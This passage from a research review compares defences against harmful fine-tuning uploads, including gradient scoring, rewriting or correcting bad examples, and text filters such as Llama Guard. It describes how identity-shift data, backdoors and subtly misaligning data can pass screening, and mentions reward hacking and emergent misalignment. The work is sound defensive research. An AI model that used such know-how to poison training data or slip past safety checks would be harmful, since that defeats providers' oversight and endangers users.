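2. If the model fails, the program computes the gradient score of every example. It fits a single bell curve to the scores, then a mixture of two.
3. If the mixture fits much better, the program assigns each example to one of the two curves and cuts at the highest score in the lower group. Otherwise, it cuts at two standard deviations above the mean.
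4. It fine-tunes the original model on the examples below the cut-off, then tests safety and, if the model is safe, task performance.
5. If the model is unsafe, the program fits the curves again to the remaining examples and lowers the cut-off. If the model is safe but does the task badly, it raises the cut-off. As in a binary search, each result narrows the range in which the next cut-off can lie.
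6. If no cut-off passes both tests within a set number of rounds, the provider rejects the file.

(As printed, the algorithm would also drop the lowest-scoring examples after a failed task test. This is presumably a slip, since those are the safest ones.)

The single curve can only handle light contamination. Suppose the benign scores form one tight cluster and the harmful scores form another, a distance Δ higher. The mean of all the scores is then λΔ above the benign cluster, and the standard deviation is Δ√(λ(1 − λ)). The cut-off falls below the harmful cluster only if

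λ + 2√(λ(1 − λ)) < 1

which requires λ to be under 0.2, however far apart the clusters are. Above that, a filter with a single curve would miss most of the harmful examples, so it needs the mixture.

Hu and colleagues tested the search on files of 1,000 examples, made up of dialogue summaries and openly harmful pairs. They ran only one round for the first two files because one was enough.

| Harmful share | ASR, no defence | ASR after one round | ASR after two rounds |
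|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 1% | |
| 30% | 98% | 2% | |
| 50% | 98% | 26% | 1% |
| 70% | 99% | 45% | 0% |
| 90% | 97% | 95% | 25% |

The second round made a large difference once half the file was harmful. When 90% was harmful, the first round barely lowered the ASR, and the second still left it at 25%, which should fail any reasonable safety test. The provider would then have to search again or reject the file. The summaries hardly suffered, scoring between 0.50 and 0.54 in every run, even when only 100 of the 1,000 examples were summaries. The score before fine-tuning was 0.34.

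Openly harmful pairs are probably the easiest kind to separate. Hu and colleagues didn't repeat this test with identity-shift data or with ordinary data that weaken refusals, and the scores for those kinds of data may not form two groups.

The search also takes more compute than the scoring alone. A contaminated file needs a second fine-tuning run, which brings a four-epoch job to about nine epochs with one round and up to 13 with two. A clean file needs only the safety test. Hu and colleagues expect harmful files to be rare, and suggest that an attacker who submits one should bear the cost.

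GradShield is not meant to stop backdoors. The backdoored Llama models that Souly and colleagues trained still refused nearly all harmful requests when the trigger was absent, so GradShield would probably end its search at the first step and release such a model without scoring any examples.

### Rewriting ordinary answers

In *Data to Defense*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) rewrite some of the ordinary answers in a file to counteract the harmful ones, without deleting anything. For instance, a rewritten answer about the uses of AI might first promise a responsible and respectful response, then mention safe use, and then list the uses.

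The method chooses between rewritten versions by their perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token. Text that the model finds predictable has a low perplexity, and text that surprises it has a high one. Liu and colleagues reason that surprising text contains something new for the model to learn, so they look for rewrites that are both cautious and surprising:

1. They collect more than 500 words and phrases about safety, such as "evidence-based", from over 300 research papers.
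2. GPT-4o rewrites an answer several times, using some of these phrases and varying the randomness of its output.
3. GPT-4o grades each version for relevance, clarity, completeness and useful knowledge. The program drops any version that scores more than 10% below the original answer.
4. The program keeps the three remaining versions with the highest perplexity for the model it is protecting.
5. GPT-4o rewrites those three, and the program repeats the selection, for five rounds in all.

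The provider can train on the rewritten examples before, during or after training on the customer's data, or at all three stages. In the main tests, 10% of the file was harmful. The rewritten examples made up 5% of the file according to the paper's text, but 10% according to its list of settings. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that the model answered safely after an attack with openly harmful data, so higher is better.

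| Defence | Llama-3-8B | Vicuna-13B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.2% | 19.2% | 11.7% |
| Ordinary safety examples in the file | 82.7% | 78.4% | 84.5% |
| Deleting the half with the highest perplexity | 51.2% | 46.2% | 37.2% |
| Rewritten examples, before | 44.6% | 43.6% | 35.3% |
| Rewritten examples, during | 83.6% | 79.6% | 72.2% |
| Rewritten examples, after | 91.7% | 93.1% | 87.5% |
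| Rewritten examples, all three stages | 99.2% | 98.3% | 96.5% |

The three-stage defence reached 100% on Llama-3 against identity-shift data. The models also stayed useful. Llama-3's helpfulness on general questions (graded from 1 to 5) was 3.91 with the three-stage defence, 3.74 with no defence and 3.62 with ordinary safety examples.

The rewritten examples compare less favourably with ordinary safety examples than the last row suggests. The ordinary examples were only in the customer's file. When the rewritten examples were also only there, they did about as well as the ordinary ones on two models and clearly worse on Mistral. Liu and colleagues did not try ordinary safety examples after the attack or at all three stages, so much of the benefit may come from the timing. They suggest that the last round of training has the most influence. They don't report how often the defended models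 refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

It isn't clear that high perplexity helps, either, because Liu and colleagues did not compare it with choosing at random among the helpful versions. They did show that the safety phrases matter a great deal, since leaving them out cut the share of safe answers on Llama-3 from 99.2% to 52.6%. Leaving out the helpfulness check cut that share to 68.7% and the model's helpfulness to 1.18, because the search favoured nonsense. *Robustifying Safety-Aligned Large Language Models through Clean Data Curation* (2024), an earlier paper by four of the same researchers, made the opposite choice and selected text with low perplexity. Its explanation, that predictable text reinforces the model's existing preference for safe answers, also sounds reasonable.

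### Correcting the bad answers

Liu and colleagues leave the harmful examples in the file. *Correct, Don't Delete* (Epifano, 2026) tests whether deleting bad examples works better than correcting them. The experiments concern emergent misalignment, so the bad examples are ordinary medical questions answered with bad advice, and correcting them means replacing that advice with good advice rather than a refusal.

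Epifano mixed 6,849 of these examples with as many ordinary conversations and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the mixture. In other runs, he took a random 10%, 25% or 50% of the bad examples and either deleted them or replaced their answers with correct ones written by a Gemini model. The rest of the file stayed the same. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers to 56 unrelated questions, averaged over three runs. The percentage was 28.5% with the original file.

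| Share of bad examples treated | Deleted | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.4% | 24.8% |
| 25% | 26.8% | 19.5% |
| 50% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

Deletion barely helped, which makes sense if the number of bad examples matters, because even the largest deletion left 3,424. Correction clearly beat deletion at 25% and 50%, but at 10% the difference could be due to chance. Correction also improved the model's medical advice. On 200 held-out questions, its answers scored 12.9 points out of 100 higher than with deletion at the 25% level, and 26.1 points higher at 50%.

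The design puts deletion at a slight disadvantage. Every run had 857 training steps, so a model with a smaller file saw each remaining example more often. With half the bad examples deleted, the model trained on bad advice about 4,570 times, compared with 3,424 times when that half was corrected. In a further test, Epifano removed this difference by replacing a quarter of the bad examples with correct answers to new medical questions. The result was 23.1%, about midway between deletion and correction. So part of the benefit of correction seems to come from having more good medical advice in the file, whichever questions it answers. Correcting the answers to the original questions may help further, but this was clear in only one of two sets of three runs.

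The content of the new answers seems to matter more than the fact that they are new. Paraphrasing a tenth of the bad advice left misalignment at 29.6%, while using the correct answers supplied with the dataset gave 25.1%, close to the result for Gemini's corrections. Asking the rewriter to be especially careful and honest made no measurable difference in a test on unrelated subjects such as bicycles and pets.

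Correction also beat deletion in two other setups, by 5.1 percentage points for Gemma 4 12B and by 14.9 points when Qwen learned from bad financial advice. The result was less clear for reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is graded instead of doing it well. Correcting a quarter of these examples lowered the hacking score by 21.0 points out of 100 compared with deletion, just short of the 21.3-point threshold for success Epifano had set in advance. Xiao and Aranguri's results on preference data were also mixed. Epifano notes that swapping the better and worse answers in the top-ranked pairs beat deleting those pairs at the largest of three sizes but not at the two smaller ones.

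None of these tests deleted more than half of the bad examples. Deletion might be good enough if the filter catches nearly all of them, so the case for correction is strongest when the filter misses many.

Correction could also make false alarms less harmful. In the worked example with 100 harmful examples, deletion removes 45 good ones, while a rewriter would keep all 45 questions and give them new answers. Epifano found some evidence that this does little harm. Rewriting 685 random examples from the whole file, about half of them harmless conversations, led to 25.7% misaligned answers, almost as low as the 24.8% from rewriting 685 bad ones. For a file with harmful requests, however, the corrected answers would mostly be refusals, and a rewriter that wrongly refused the 45 good requests would teach the model to over-refuse. For specialist files, the rewriter also has to know the right answer,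 which may be difficult.

If the provider can rewrite only some examples, having a language model read them may be the best way to choose which. Epifano first tried influence scores and other gradient methods. The best of these predicted the effect of deleting a group of examples well on the ten groups used to develop it (a correlation of 0.87) but not on 20 new groups (−0.05). Correcting the 685 examples that this method ranked highest left 25.1% of the fine-tuned model's answers misaligned, compared with 22.3% after correcting the 685 that a language model judged most harmful. The judging cost only a few dollars.

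Corrections can also repair a model that has already been trained on the harmful data. Epifano trained the models from the original file for 107 more steps. Misaligned answers fell from 28.5% to 14.9% with ordinary conversations, and to 2.4% with corrected medical answers. Correct answers to other medical questions worked about as well, at 2.5%, so a provider may not need to find the bad examples if it knows what subject they cover. Epifano did not check whether the misalignment returns when a prompt resembles the original training data. *Conditional misalignment* found that it can after similar repairs.

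## Text filters, and the defences tested on the same attacks

Epifano found that having a language model read the examples was a better way to choose which ones to correct than ranking them by their gradients. Reading the examples is also the simplest way to screen uploaded training data. A text filter judges an example by its wording alone, so it needs no trial run and no access to the model's weights, and a provider can use the same filter for every model it trains.

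### How text filters judge an example

OpenAI's Moderation tool is a classifier that scores a text in several categories, such as hate, self-harm and violence, and flags text that breaks the rules. To screen a file, a provider runs every example through the tool and deletes those it flags.

Llama Guard is a language model that Meta fine-tuned for moderation. It takes a list of hazard categories and a conversation, and outputs either "safe" or "unsafe" with the category. It can judge an answer in light of the request, so a refusal to explain bomb-making can count as safe even though the request is unsafe. A filter that scores the whole text at once may flag this exchange because of the request and delete a good refusal.

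A model judge is a general language model with written instructions. For example, Hu and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a scale of 1 to 5 for grading their fine-tuned models' answers. An answer gets a 4 if it expresses willingness to follow unsafe instructions, even if it contains no harmful details. A provider that applied a rule like this to training examples might catch some identity-shift data, and it could change the rule without training a new classifier. The GPT-4 judge that Qi and colleagues used had different instructions and flagged none of their ten identity-shift examples, so the wording of the rule may matter a good deal.

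### What providers screen

Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* is a guide for customers who fine-tune OpenAI's models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. As of the March 2025 version, Microsoft screens the training data at import and fails the job if harmful content exceeds a set severity. It then tests the trained model before the customer can deploy it.

OpenAI's guides focus more on checking the finished model. *Vision fine-tuning*, its guide to training on images, describes a safety assessment that starts once the job is complete. But OpenAI also rejects some files, and customers complain that they can't tell why. In *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a thread on the company's forum, a customer reports that the public Moderation tool flagged hardly any of a dataset that the fine-tuning service then rejected as unsafe. In another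 thread, *Fine-tuning blocked*, one customer describes rejected data as clean and fully within the rules, and another complains that the service blocked a dataset a month after they had prepared it. The customers may be wrong about how clean their data was, but their accounts suggest that OpenAI's screening of uploads differs from its public tool.

Text filters can also block data that a customer needs. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, describes a job that failed because the file contained violent content, which could not be deleted because it was essential to a classifier. Microsoft had already let the organisation modify the content filters on its deployed models, but that permission did not cover the training data. Anyone who trains a model to recognise violent threats will have the same problem, because the training file must include examples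 of them.

### Six defences against three kinds of data

Most papers in this field compare a new defence with only a few others. The GradShield paper has one of the broader comparisons, with two text filters and four other data defences. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 dialogue summaries plus 100 harmful examples of one kind at a time. The openly harmful pairs come from the LAT-Harmful dataset, and the toxic conversations come from Anthropic's red-teaming data.

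SafeInstr added 100 safety examples to the file, and BackdoorAlign added 11 with a secret string. SEAL ranked the examples by learned weights, and GradShield ranked them by their gradients. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on 100 harmful questions, with the average grade (1 to 5) in brackets. The identity-shift figures are averages over five runs.

| Defence | Openly harmful pairs | Toxic conversations | Identity-shift data |
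|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no fine-tuning | 4% (1.16) | 4% (1.16) | 0% (1.00) |
| None | 98% (4.96) | 16% (1.31) | 75% (3.75) |
| OpenAI Moderation | 75% (3.86) | 21% (1.33) | 29% (1.92) |
| Llama Guard | 7% (1.21) | 11% (1.12) | 53% (2.98) |
| SafeInstr | 93% (4.85) | 0% (1.00) | 8% (1.24) |
| BackdoorAlign | 84% (4.44) | 2% (1.12) | 11% (1.37) |
| SEAL | 98% (4.97) | 15% (1.24) | not tested |
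| GradShield | 1% (1.04) | 6% (1.20) | 1% (1.01) |

GradShield is the only defence that did well in all three columns. Llama Guard did nearly as well on openly harmful pairs. With 100 test questions, its 7% is not clearly different from GradShield's 1%, or from the original model's 4%. Summary quality was about the same with every defence.

On toxic conversations, SafeInstr and BackdoorAlign had a lower ASR than both GradShield and the original model. That may mean they made the model refuse more than before. Hu and colleagues did not test over-refusal, so the table doesn't show whether the model also refused more harmless requests.

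### Why the order changes

A good text filter can delete most openly harmful pairs, because the harm is visible in the text. It has to catch nearly all of them, though, since Qi and colleagues broke the refusals of GPT-3.5 Turbo with only ten. OpenAI Moderation may therefore have caught most of the pairs and still left enough to produce the 75%.

Identity-shift data contain little that a text filter can detect. Average ASR was 53% with Llama Guard and 75% with no defence, but the Llama Guard results varied so much between runs (a standard deviation of 25 percentage points) that the difference could be chance.

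The result for OpenAI Moderation is odd. When Hu and colleagues plotted the tool's scores, identity-shift data looked no more harmful than ordinary data. Yet filtering with the tool cut the ASR from 75% with no defence to 29%, too large a drop to be chance. The tool must have removed examples that mattered to the attack, but the paper doesn't explain which ones.

Unlike filters, safety examples don't rely on detecting bad data, so their effect doesn't depend on how innocent the data look. It depends on whether the file also trains the model to comply with harmful requests, which is the opposite of what the safety examples teach. Openly harmful pairs do this, unlike identity-shift data, and SafeInstr barely lowered the ASR of attacks that used them.

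The simple formula for competing examples predicts that a model trained on 100 safety examples and 100 harmful ones would refuse half the time. The model actually refused 7% of the time, perhaps because the two sets of requests came from different collections and it learned to refuse one kind and answer the other.

The columns also differ in how Hu and colleagues trained the models. The identity-shift runs had five epochs instead of three and a learning rate three times as high. These settings increase the effect of both the harmful data and the safety examples, which may account for some of SafeInstr's success in those runs.

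### How much the settings matter

Hu and colleagues designed GradShield, one of the defences they compared, and some of their choices may have helped it. They chose "I" and "Sure" as GradShield's signal after watching models train on LAT-Harmful, which also supplied the openly harmful pairs in the test. The request that GradShield uses for scoring comes from AdvBench, as do the test questions. GradShield also fits its cut-off to each file, whereas the text filters ran with their default labels. OpenAI's tool returns scores as well as labels, so a provider could have set a lower threshold and caught more harmful examples, but this would also have deleted more good ones.

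The settings used for the competing defences are a bigger problem. The paper gives none for SEAL, although SEAL's results depend on which safe data is chosen and what percentage of examples is kept. The 98% result for SEAL could therefore be due to the method or to how it was set up.

BackdoorAlign's 84% is also far above the 10.6% that its designers, Wang and colleagues, got with the same numbers of summaries, harmful pairs and safety examples. They used the older Llama-2, different harmful pairs, and safety examples that matched the categories of their test questions. Hu and colleagues had to shorten three of the 11 safety examples to fit a length limit. Any of these differences could have contributed to the gap.

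Hu and colleagues repeated the test on openly harmful pairs with four other tasks. The table gives the ASR.

| Defence | News labels | School mathematics | Easier science questions | Harder science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 97% | 96% | 99% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 87% | 52% | 98% | 91% |
| SafeInstr | 93% | 96% | 94% | 95% |
| BackdoorAlign | 77% | 78% | 61% | 75% |
| GradShield | 5% | 0% | 4% | 5% |

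GradShield's lead is too large and consistent to be luck. It also held on three other models, two from the Llama family and one from Qwen, where the ASR was 0% or 1% with GradShield and at least 96% without it. But this test did not include Llama Guard, the only other defence that came close in the first test.

OpenAI Moderation judges each example separately, so changing the task shouldn't change which harmful pairs it removes. Yet the ASR ranged from 52% to 98% across tasks. Either the task data greatly change the effect of the surviving pairs, or single runs vary by tens of percentage points. In both cases, the gap between BackdoorAlign's 84% and SafeInstr's 93% is weak evidence that BackdoorAlign is the better defence.

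Tests by Ham and colleagues also support the good result for Llama Guard. A version tuned on similar data kept harmful answers below 2% even when half the file was harmful. So for openly harmful uploads, a strong text filter may be nearly as good as a gradient score, and it is much simpler to run.

### Comparison with SPARD's tests

Chen and colleagues compared SPARD with a different group of defences. Only SafeInstr also appears in GradShield's tables, but both papers tested it on LAT-Harmful, one of SPARD's four sets of harmful data. In Chen and colleagues' tests, SafeInstr's ASR was 76.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and 90.1% for Llama-3.2-3B, against 91.9% and 99.0% with no defence. Hu and colleagues got 93% and 98%. The two teams used different models, tasks and ways of counting a success, but both found that a modest number of safety examples isn't enough to defend a model against this data.

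The next table gives averages over all four sets of harmful data. Each cell gives the ASR, then accuracy on the customer's task. Lisa alternates between safety examples and the customer's data. SafeGrad removes the part of the customer's gradient that conflicts with safety.

| Defence | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | Llama-3.2-3B, mathematics | Qwen2.5-7B, science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no fine-tuning | 19.0%, 77.7% | 30.6%, 62.3% | 19.0%, 77.6% |
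| None | 87.9%, 86.8% | 91.4%, 72.3% | 40.3%, 83.7% |
| SafeInstr | 73.6%, 86.3% | 82.0%, 72.2% | 41.7%, 84.2% |
| Lisa | 19.1%, 78.5% | 24.2%, 65.0% | 18.8%, 78.9% |
| SafeGrad | 30.2%, 85.7% | 71.8%, 64.3% | 20.6%, 83.3% |
| SPARD | 9.5%, 85.8% | 12.1%, 71.2% | 14.5%, 83.3% |

The last column casts some doubt on the idea that safety examples work when the damage is mild. Fine-tuning on the science questions did far less harm than fine-tuning on mathematics, probably in part because it lasted three epochs instead of ten, yet SafeInstr didn't help at all. Chen and colleagues used about three safety examples for every ten harmful ones, while Hu and colleagues used one for every harmful one. So SafeInstr's success against toxic conversations and identity-shift data may depend on the higher ratio of safety examples, as well as on the kind of data.

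Lisa looks safe mostly because it changed the model so little. On mathematics, it raised Qwen's accuracy by less than one percentage point, compared with nine for ordinary fine-tuning, so a customer would be paying for almost no improvement. SafeGrad was a good compromise on Qwen, but on Llama it left the ASR at 71.8% and lost most of the improvement on the task. A provider that tests on only one model could easily pick the wrong defence.

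The defences also differ in cost. SafeInstr added 3% to the training time, SPARD 8%, Lisa 10% and SafeGrad 54%.

### Comparison with Antibody's tests

In *Antibody*, Nguyen and colleagues tested none of the defences in GradShield's tables. They criticise SEAL but did not run it. They compared their method with Lisa, and with Vaccine and Booster, both of which change the original safety training so that harmful data do less damage later. A fifth of each fine-tuning file was harmful. Averaged over four tasks on Llama-2-7B, 33.6% of answers were harmful with no defence, 40.9% with Vaccine, 19.0% with Booster, 15.3% with Lisa and 7.0% with *Antibody*.

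These tests do provide a second check on Lisa, which again lowered harm but also made the models learn less. All three models tested were less accurate at mathematics with Lisa than with undefended fine-tuning.

Combining defences worked well. Nguyen and colleagues used Booster for the safety training and Lisa for the fine-tuning, which cut harmful answers to 1.8% on Llama-2-7B, close to *Antibody*'s 1.3% on the same three tasks. On Gemma-2-9B, the combination did better than *Antibody*, with 2.7% against 4.7%. Testing each defence alone can therefore understate what a provider could achieve with several. GradShield's tables include no combinations, though Llama Guard plus SafeInstr would be an obvious one to try, because each did well where the other failed.

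File size also affected the results. With Booster, harmful answers rose from 9% to 44% when Nguyen and colleagues enlarged the file from 1,000 to 2,500 examples while keeping the harmful share the same. GradShield's tables use files of about 1,000 examples, so a ranking based on them might not hold for larger files.

The three papers' percentages are not directly comparable, because the models, harmful data, measures and strength of the training all differ. With mathematics problems and roughly a tenth of the file harmful, undefended fine-tuning gave an ASR of 97% in GradShield's tests but only 15.6% harmful answers in *Antibody*'s. Hu and colleagues used a learning rate ten times as high. Their LoRA settings, by the usual convention, also multiply the trained update by 4, compared with 0.125 in the other two papers. *Antibody*'s protection starts to weaken noticeably at Hu and colleagues'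 learning rate, so it might do worse in their setup than in its own.

Each of the three papers finds its own method the best overall. The models are also fairly small, with at most 14 billion weights. The largest, Qwen2.5-14B, had an undefended ASR of 24.0% on mathematics mixed with BeaverTails data, compared with 83.6% for the 7-billion-weight version. This is only one comparison, and *TamperBench* found no such advantage for a larger Llama model, but it means that results for small models may not carry over to the models that providers sell.

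### Data designed to pass

The harmful examples in SPARD's and *Antibody*'s tables are all harmful requests with compliant answers, which a text filter has the best chance of catching. Only GradShield's tables include data that look innocent, and their identity-shift examples date from 2023. Hu and colleagues left out backdoored and encoded data. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.
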